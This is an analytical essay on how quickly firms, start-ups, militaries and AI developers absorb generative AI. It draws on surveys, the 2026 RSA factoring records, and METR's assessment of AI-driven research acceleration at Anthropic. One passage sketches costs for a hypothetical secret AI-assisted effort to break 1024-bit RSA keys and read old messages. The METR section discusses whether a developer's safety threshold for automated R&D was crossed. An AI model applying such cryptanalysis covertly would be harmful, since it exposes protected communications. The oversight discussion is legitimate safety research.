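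The last two rows are consistent with each other. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week would raise their total output by less than 4% even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI saved workers time equal to about 1.4% of all hours worked in late 2024.

Hours are becoming a less reliable measure, though. Someone can spend ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then works for the rest of the day. The amount of text the models produce captures more of this work, and OpenAI has published figures on it.

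### Deeper use at firms that already had it

*How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. It measures use in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. Between June 2025 and March 2026, customers' output tokens grew about sevenfold. Among organizations that had adopted the product by June 2025, use grew roughly fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months.

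Firms' total use of ChatGPT grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that were already customers in June 2025, whose use quadrupled, and the rest came from new customers. A count of adopting firms would have missed the growth among existing customers.

The growth also sped up at all of these firms at the same time, in early 2026, whether they had adopted ChatGPT recently or two years before. If each firm had needed, say, a year to learn how to use the tool, the firms that adopted earlier would have sped up earlier. The researchers therefore think the cause was something that affected all customers. They don't identify it, but better models or a product change would fit. This is some evidence that better AI can increase use without each firm first finishing a long process of its own.

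Higher token use doesn't show that the firms reorganized. An insurer whose adjusters use four times as many tokens may have let AI settle small claims, or the adjusters may be getting longer answers to the same questions. The researchers acknowledge that they don't measure work products, productivity or changes in organizational routines. Their data also cover only ChatGPT Enterprise, so a firm that moved its staff from another company's model to ChatGPT would appear to be using more AI.

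People appear to have used ChatGPT more for personal assistance than as part of redesigned work. Six months after their firm adopted it, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. The leading uses by message count were much the same in every industry. If insurers had rebuilt their claims departments around ChatGPT, insurance work might stand out more, although the categories are broad and could hide it.

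Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. The people with the authority to change how a department works were not the heaviest users, though a manager can redesign a process without sending many messages.

Three of the paper's five researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two contributed as paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its customers increasingly use its product. The researchers are fairly candid about the paper's limits, and the growth is too large to be explained by how they present it, but outsiders can't easily check the underlying records. The data end in March 2026 and overwhelmingly cover ordinary ChatGPT use rather than coding agents.

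### Integration into the business

Bonney and colleagues come closer to measuring absorption because they distinguish between workers who use AI for their own tasks and firms that build it into business functions. Most firms had not built it in widely. Of those that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, business strategy, and IT, and two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks.

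The researchers found that firms that used AI in more functions, had workers use it for more tasks and invested more in their operations to support it tended to perform better commercially. But firms were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI if they had built it into more functions or invested more in it. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, workers' own use of AI had no significant connection with job cuts.

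This is what one would expect if personal use changes an organization little and integration changes it more. The data can't show whether integration or success came first, since a firm that is doing well has more money to spend on AI. Job cuts are also a poor measure of absorption, because an insurer could retrain its adjusters to investigate fraud and change completely without dismissing anyone.

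AI-related job cuts were rare, occurring in 2% of firms. The Census Bureau had asked about employment two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Tabarrok compares the two surveys. The share of businesses reporting no effect on their total employment was 94.6% in the earlier survey and 95.7% in the later one.

The clearest recent sign of changed processes comes from a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the product itself with AI coding tools.

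Replacing a supplier with an in-house product is a real change to how a firm works, and companies could hardly have done it with the chatbots of 2023. The survey doesn't show how much money the switch saved or whether the new software was any good. Respondents also described themselves as "scaling", and people who answer a consultancy's AI survey are probably keener on AI than most.

### Which established firms move first

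American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for those that didn't. Adopters also tended to have spent more per employee on research, administration and sales in earlier years, which the researchers use as a rough measure of organizational capability. That pattern was weaker when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. Among adopters, larger companies used ChatGPT less per employee, so adopting early doesn't imply that a large firm has absorbed more.

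A correlation like this may only mean that rich companies buy more of everything. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) offers better evidence that earlier changes make a firm quicker to adopt AI. Schubert studied firms that had to offer more remote work during the pandemic because other employers in their local labour markets were offering it. That pressure had little to do with AI, so he could separate the effect of remote work from the effect of being well run or technically advanced.

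Schubert estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's job advertisements offering remote work in 2021–22 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points. When comparing occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. Remote work had led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills adopted generative AI faster when it suited their work. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

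But the effect was larger at companies that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets this to mean that remote work had gone badly there and managers hoped AI would make up for it. Experience with one technology can therefore speed up adoption of the next either by building skills or by creating a problem to solve. Also, a job advertisement that mentions AI shows only that a firm wants to use it.

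### Small effects on output so far

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, and 89% reported no effect from AI over the previous three years. A small effect would be hard for an executive to notice. If an insurer's sales per employee normally rise or fall by 5% a year, nobody could tell from its accounts whether AI had added 1%. The answers therefore rule out a large gain at most firms, but not a small one. The three-year period, which ended in January 2026, also included the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

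National data are consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on American productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors (St. Louis Fed, *AI and Productivity*, 2026), but they have good reason to sound optimistic.

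The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by 1.4% on average and by 2.25% in the United States. The American figure is about 0.75 percentage points a year, compared with a rise of 0.9 points in the annual growth of output per hour during the computer boom after 1995. If the executives are right, AI will have produced a gain of nearly that size within about six years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the computer boom began 14 years after IBM's first personal computer.

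Their forecast deserves some scepticism. The researcher Mark Ma reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Firms have been good at predicting whether they would use AI. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census survey implied that 22% would be using it six months later, and by July between 21% and 22% were. AI's effect on sales per employee is much harder to predict, and few of these executives had seen any effect to extrapolate from.

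Some firms may have lost output in the meantime, as the productivity J-curve implies. The best evidence concerns an older kind of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in production. Adopting AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, mostly at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older establishments occurred because they abandoned structured production management. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

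That suggests a delay of several years for a factory that puts AI into its core process, but it may not apply to an office where staff can stop using a chatbot that doesn't help. The insurer falls somewhere in between, because settling claims is its core process but a failed trial wouldn't leave it with useless robots. The early adopters are also a limited guide to ordinary firms, because AI was rare at the time. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018.

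### Faster first steps and longer queues

One would expect generative AI to raise output first in programming. In three experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. These early assistants suggested lines of code, and today's agents can do far more.

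A completed coding task isn't yet a product, however. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, coordinate with other teams and wait for colleagues to review the code. By the bottleneck rule, if writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a feature, doubling its speed makes the whole process only about 18% faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is about this distinction between writing and releasing software, and compares several generations of coding tools. Released software is a better measure of absorption than completed coding tasks because it depends on the review and coordination that a firm would have to change.

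Code review can take longer than before if AI produces more code than people can check. Similarly, if AI helps scientists in a research department think of hypotheses faster but they can't run more experiments, the list of untested ideas could grow and testing could become the bottleneck.

A longer queue of ideas can be useful. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year gains if it can choose them from 200 good ideas instead of 40. The gain depends on how well the laboratory can tell which ideas are best, and is probably smaller than the gain from running more experiments.

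For the insurer, the equivalent would be an AI that drafts decisions in seconds for the same 12 lawyers to approve. Drafts would queue for approval, and managers would see from the queue where to reorganize next, much sooner than a factory owner in 1905 could have seen the drawbacks of a line shaft. To clear the queue, they would still have to decide which claims a lawyer no longer has to read.

### What customers are willing to pay

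AI developers' revenues may be a useful measure of absorption because firms usually stop paying for tools they find useless. Carollo and colleagues note that these developers already account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

Revenue from generative AI was still small at the end of 2025 compared with the cost of the work that AI might do. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of roughly $30 billion a year, according to figures from the AI Futures Project and Amodei. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $15 trillion a year that American employers pay in wages and benefits, and the employers' own spending was a smaller share because much of the revenue came from individual subscribers and other countries. The share has probably risen since, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

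AI vendors' revenue can overstate or understate what their customers gain. A company may pay for AI for two years while it experiments, just as factories bought electric motors long before they changed their layouts. Or it may save $10 million with a tool that costs $100,000. Falling prices also make revenue harder to compare over time, because customers can use much more AI without spending more. Rapid revenue growth is therefore better evidence that firms expect AI to be useful than that they have changed how they work.

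### Is this faster than computers?

Workers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers. In 1984, three years after IBM released its first personal computer, about 25% of American workers used a computer at work, and by 1989 about 37% did, according to the census figures in Alan Krueger's study of computers and wages. Generative AI reached 41% of workers three years after ChatGPT's release. The real gap may be larger, because some of the workers counted in 1984 were using older machines that had been in offices for years.

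Bick, Blandin and Deming made a similar comparison with data from late 2024 and found that workplace adoption of generative AI had been about as fast as that of the personal computer. Generative AI has since pulled ahead. Much of the difference comes from the equipment and networks that firms had installed over the previous 40 years. An office worker in 1984 needed an employer to buy a machine that cost thousands of dollars, while one in 2025 could open a free website on an existing computer.

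No such comparison exists for absorption. Brynjolfsson and Hitt could show that returns on computers were several times larger over seven years than over one, but ChatGPT has existed for only four. They also measured computers by their dollar value, but firms mostly rent AI by the month, and some of their staff use personal accounts that nobody records. No official survey in the early 1980s asked companies how many of their functions used computers or whether they had redesigned any jobs. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin, of the Census Bureau, argues that statisticians are in much better shape to study AI than they were to study the internet economy in 1999.

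Generative AI, like computers before it, also changes while firms are absorbing it. A company that planned its workflow around the chatbot of 2023 found two years later that an agent could do several of the steps by itself. It may have to reorganize again before it has benefited from the first attempt. Or it may be able to skip some of the work of reorganizing, in which case firms that waited lost little. A firm that waited looks slow if its absorption is timed from 2023, but it might look very fast if timed from the release of the model it finally reorganized around.

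### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest test of whether firms are absorbing AI faster would compare firms that adopted it at different times. If firms that adopted it in 2026 gained as much in one year as 2024 adopters did in two, the cause could be faster absorption or the better models they started with. Researchers would therefore need to record, for each major model release, how long firms took to change their work and raise their output.

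Most of the data needed to measure how fast firms absorb generative AI already exists. OpenAI knows when each customer adopted ChatGPT and how its use developed, and the Census Bureau knows what many of the same firms produce and how many people they employ. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers how long adoption takes, the share of staff using AI and the effect on productivity. But a dated record of reorganization is missing. It would show when a firm changed who approves a decision, removed a step or gave a task to AI entirely.

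With that record, researchers could compare firms that reorganized with firms that only gave staff the tool. British establishments under new American owners took two or three years to get more out of their computers. If firms that reorganized around a 2026 model had gained clearly more than the others by the end of 2027, firms would be absorbing AI faster than those establishments absorbed computers. If both groups had gained equally, the gains would be coming from better models with little need for reorganization, and the history of computers would be a poor guide. If neither group had gained much while their use of AI kept doubling, an insurer with a six-month lead would face little threat from its rivals but would also have gained little from the lead.

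## Gains that do not require restructuring a large firm

The insurer needs three years because it must rebuild an old claims department. Investors could instead start a new insurer with no old department to rebuild. The existing insurer could also bring in outsiders, human or AI, to speed up the rebuilding. Or it could let a small team use AI on one valuable problem without changing the rest of the company. Small teams have produced impressive results within weeks, although in the best-documented case another company did better 16 days later.

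### Firms built around AI

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same industry and age. Their main sample came from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains young companies. Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm* reports that the sample included 2,891 firms from 2020 to 2024, of which 990 labelled themselves as AI companies. The AI firms were about 25% smaller, and their hierarchies were half a level flatter. Engineers made up a 13% greater share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each roughly 15% lower.

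The raw gap was much larger, at about 13 employees against 42, but most of it disappears after adjusting for industry and age. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that in a broader sample of venture-backed firms, the AI companies were only 12% smaller.

Giving staff AI tools didn't explain why AI start-ups were smaller. Their job advertisements mentioned tools such as coding assistants 2.6 times as often, but firms whose advertisements mentioned them weren't smaller once Kim and Koning allowed for other factors. The smaller firms were those that had built AI into what they sold. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, customers use a model to produce their slides, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. A design agency using the same model would still need someone to handle each client.

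Investors valued the AI firms about as highly as the others, which implies more value per employee. But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and a start-up may call itself an AI company because investors like the label. The staffing data are from January 2025, so they predate the agents firms use now.

A field experiment offers better evidence because firms were randomly assigned to learn about reorganizing. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 start-ups in a training programme. All of them received access to leading models, technical training and about $25,000 in credits and software. Of these, 255 chosen at random also attended weekly one-hour workshops on how other companies had reorganized around AI, while the other 260 had workshops on general entrepreneurship.

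Over ten weeks, the first group found 44% more uses for AI than the control group and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, and their demand for staff was no higher.

The revenue figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the beginning. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one success that went from no revenue to $40,000. Buteau notes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that some of the data were self-reported and that only internal tasks, such as building the product, sped up. Interviewing customers and pitching to investors did not, probably because they depend on other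 people's time.

Both groups had the same models, so the experiment shows the value of knowing where to use AI rather than of having it first. If about ten hours of workshops can create an advantage, a competitor can probably learn the same lessons nearly as fast. New firms still have some resistance to using AI. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarizes a study of 199 founders whose use of AI depended on their willingness to delegate as well as on how capable they thought the models were.

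### Markets that need capital, licences or trust

Being able to operate with a small staff helps an entrant most where the main obstacle was hiring enough people. Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2025, less than three years after launching it. Customers could try Cursor without a regulator's approval and stop using it if it failed.

Lemonade, an American insurer built around software and AI since its founding in 2015, took much longer. It sold its first policies in 2016 and reached $1 billion in annual premiums in 2025, roughly 0.1% of the American market for property and casualty insurance. Its early AI was far weaker than today's, so a new company might grow faster. But American regulators become concerned when an insurer's annual premiums exceed about three times its capital reserves. An insurer that wants $3 billion in premiums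 therefore needs about $1 billion in capital, even if it employs only 13 people.

A start-up can avoid part of the wait by working with a licensed insurer, which carries the risk while the start-up sells the policies and handles the claims. This is much faster than obtaining licences in every state, but the start-up depends on a partner that can raise its fees or copy its methods. The start-up could also sell its claims software to established insurers. Many AI start-ups do something similar, and it gives the leader's rivals a way to catch up without building the software themselves.

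When starting a company is cheaper, more companies also enter the market. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports that venture investors focused on the industries most affected by generative AI have made about 8% more initial investments, and that these have been about 12% smaller. Someone who starts a company to exploit a six-month lead may soon face several others with similar plans.

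### Help with the reorganization

AI developers now place their own engineers inside client firms, a practice that the software company Palantir popularized as "forward-deployed engineering". OpenAI set up such a team in 2025. The engineers learn how the client works, connect the model to its systems and rebuild a process with its staff. AI agents can do part of this work, such as finding where claims are delayed and rewriting the software that routes them.

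There is no good evidence yet on how much time either kind of help saves. Companies publish success stories, but these rarely show how quickly the same client would have changed without help.

The closest evidence on whether outsiders can speed up a reorganization comes from an experiment that predates generative AI. Nicholas Bloom and other economists gave a random group of Indian textile plants five months of help from an international consultancy, and reported in 2013 that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the comparison plants. So outsiders can speed up a reorganization considerably. But the consultants mostly introduced established practices, such as regular maintenance and better stock control, and nobody yet has a similarly proven design for an AI-run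 claims department.

Who gets outside help matters at least as much as how well it works. In the earlier example, an insurer has a six-month lead, a 36-month reorganization and an eventual gain of $10 million a month. Suppose outside help halves the reorganization time.

| Who gets the help | Leader's total gain over its rivals |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 million |
| The leader and its rivals | $60 million |
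| Only the leader | $150 million |
| Only the rivals | −$30 million |

A firm that takes 36 months to reorganize loses the equivalent of 18 months of the full gain, and one that takes 18 months loses nine. Help that only the leader gets therefore adds $90 million, more than its six-month lead is worth without that help. If only the rivals get help, they overtake the leader despite starting later.

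A firm would find it hard to keep an AI developer's help exclusive. The developer usually wants to sell to the whole industry, and its engineers can apply general lessons from the first client to the next. For a while, though, there may be too few good engineers to meet demand, which would favour whoever hired them first.

### The RSA records

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of numbers made this way and challenged people to factor them. Until September 2026, the largest that anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, which took tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). Two small efforts then broke that record within weeks.

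| Number | Size | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 processor-core-years over a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days over about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years (about 11,000 GPU-days) over ten days |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with a known algorithm and an existing open-source program. Cognition's AI agent, Devin, helped move the slowest parts to GPUs and tune them. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computing cost at about $414,000. Lu estimated that the most demanding stage cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known method.

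Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor the larger RSA-896, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Claude also adapted existing software to GPUs and that the calculation ran on idle machines. Neither company had to reorganize a department or persuade a customer first.

The competitor caught up 16 days later, which is better evidence that two companies had reached a similar ability separately than that one can copy another in that time. Lu published the technical details on September 9. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives ten days for RSA-896, and if that was all computing time, Weis started the calculation at about the time Lu published. Weis's software was therefore probably almost ready before Lu explained the method. Lu may also have started long before September. *What's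 the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) cites a Cognition engineer who mentioned seven months of work, though the company's first posts may have been partly in jest.

A third company, Google DeepMind, joined them in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that its agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less work for 1024-bit RSA. The 2048-bit keys in common use are still far too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

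### Anthropic's enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, which would be about ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent did as much in an hour as a person. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

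Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic told the *New York Times* in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

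If Mestre is right that the findings match, another team had the result before Anthropic announced it, whether or not that team's work influenced Claude. Anthropic's agents may have saved years of searching, but biologists still have to find out what the enzymes do, and a drug company would have to test any treatment on patients. Such work can take years. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, but regulators did not approve a therapy based on it until late 2023.

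Patents could make a short lead in biology last much longer. The University of California and its partners filed their first CRISPR patent application in May 2012, and the Broad Institute filed a competing one about seven months later, in December. Filing first didn't settle who held the rights, but they were valuable enough that the two sides were still in court in 2025 over who had first invented the use of CRISPR in animal and plant cells. A patent application also has to state a use for the invention, which is difficult for an enzyme system whose function is unknown.

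### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a study of how armed forces adopt innovations, Michael Horowitz found that demanding reorganizations slow imitators down. Under his adoption-capacity theory, the speed of adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Reorganization is easier for a force that spends more on experiments, has fewer long-established habits and defines its main task broadly.

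Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganization. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it lost its lead to the American and Japanese navies, which did more to develop carriers as their main striking force. Navies had to train and promote aviators, invent new tactics and accept that battleships were no longer central. The Royal Navy also shared control of its aircraft with the air force until the late 1930s. Most navies never mastered carrier warfare on a large scale. The United States has dominated it since the Second World War, and rivals found it very hard to catch up.

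Nuclear weapons also cost a great deal, but an air force could use the first ones with bombers and crews much like those it already had. The United States therefore had a new kind of power almost as soon as it had the bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. On Horowitz's account, countries that can afford an innovation like this can adopt it without first rebuilding their armed forces. The leader gains an immediate advantage, but rivals can also catch up more easily.

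The four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't become a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to start a war to keep others from building them. A more ruthless government, or one with a larger stockpile, might have gained much more in that time.

Horowitz has compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with a single weapon, so its military uses could differ in how much reorganization they require. Reorganizing an army around autonomous vehicles would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. An AI that finds weaknesses in enemy computers could help an existing team of hackers at once, so it would be more dangerous than autonomous vehicles in the hands of a group with a short lead.

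### When a narrow gain could be decisive

A gain from one narrow problem could give a firm or a government a decisive advantage under these conditions:

- A small team can use the result without waiting for customers, regulators or the rest of the organization.
- The gain is large compared with the market or the opponent.
- The team acts before anyone else obtains the same result or finds a defence.
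- The effects remain after rivals get the same AI.

A secret version of the RSA work could meet some of these conditions. If Weis had told nobody and attacked 1024-bit keys instead, the standard formula for the algorithm's running time implies that each key would have needed about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. At Lu's cost per GPU-day, that is about $28 million a key. With 100,000 GPUs, a company could have broken about five keys in 16 days, if the last stage of the calculation ran well on that many machines.

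The company could then have read old messages protected by those keys, and rivals couldn't have made the messages secret again by breaking keys themselves. But five keys would give the company a decisive advantage only if they protected something extraordinarily important. Many organizations also moved to longer keys years ago, which limits the damage. In this case, computing power would have been the main limit on what the company could gain from a short lead, and organizational absorption would hardly have mattered.

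A narrow gain can also last for decades without growing large enough to be decisive. Renaissance Technologies, a secretive trading firm with a few hundred employees, earned about 66% a year before fees in its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. The fund made its owners very rich but didn't give them control of the financial markets. The firm limited the fund's size because its methods could only invest a certain amount of money profitably.

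To find out whether AI makes decisive gains more likely, researchers would need to know when a team first had a result, how it used the result privately, and when someone else reached it independently. The public cases may make narrow leads look shorter than they are, because Cognition and Anthropic announced their results. A company profiting from a secret method would have a strong reason not to announce it. Confidential reports to a regulator, published years later, could reveal such cases.

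New firms are easier to track because American insurers report their premiums to state regulators every year. If insurers built around AI and founded since 2023 took a tenth of a state's car insurance market by 2030, that would suggest capital and licences are weaker barriers than Lemonade's history implies. Researchers could then use records of when each entrant got its models to determine whether the winners had them first or used them better.

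## How fast AI developers absorb their own models

An AI developer should be able to absorb a new model faster than any of its customers. It has no outside buyer to persuade, and its researchers know the tool because they built it and used its predecessor every day. Most of their work is software, which the model can read and change, and they can often check a result by running a test.

Anthropic's figures on its own code suggest that some of this absorption takes months. *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code the typical engineer merged into the company's software each day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. The amount was 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times a quarter later, when staff had a much better model, and about eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By comparison,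 the British establishments under new American owners needed two or three years to get more out of their computers.

But engineers can write far more code without the company's models improving any faster. For evidence on that, outsiders depend mainly on one investigation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including data on unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. But as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the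 Teams Building AI* (2026), METR had only restricted use of Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

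Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. That material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check the evidence behind some of METR's most important judgements.

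The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8× |
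| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9× |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of its old progress in one year. The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 is partly an error. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

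These scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track wider abilities. Anthropic's models now also get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see. METR's next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure".

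Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

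The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

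METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when it began.

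The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) has proposed one such cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year. In a later comment there, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but one of similar size appeared in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method a year later.

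This would explain why the pace of the leading models overall has doubled only once. If Anthropic's agents had added a second doubling, one might expect four times the original pace. It also fits METR's remark about late 2025. It fits less well with the 80%, but that figure is METR's estimate of what sustains the faster pace now, and the evidence for it is confidential. The public scores are consistent with both explanations, because either could produce a steady doubling of the pace. A further acceleration in 2027 would be evidence for AI assistance, since there is no obvious reason why a training method adopted once would keep increasing the pace.

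### From one task to the whole company

There is better documentation of how much smaller a gain is for the whole company than for a single task. These figures are for Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

| What changed | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code after the model optimized it, in one test | 52× |
| Code merged per engineer | 8× |
| Staff productivity, by the staff's own estimate | 4× |
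| Staff productivity, by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate | 1.55× |
| Overall progress implied by Greenblatt's estimate | about 1.2× |

The first figure comes from a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It adds that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. The figure measures how fast the code runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows, but it shows how large an improvement can be on a problem with a clear score.

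Anthropic says the figure of eight times as much code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Under the bottleneck rule, the rest of an engineer's job limits the gain from faster coding.

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey in March. People asked about a new tool tend to remember the work it transformed and forget the work that now takes up their day. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

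An earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6 drew 16 answers, which reported gains of 30% to 700%. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used survey results for that model in a risk report and found that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

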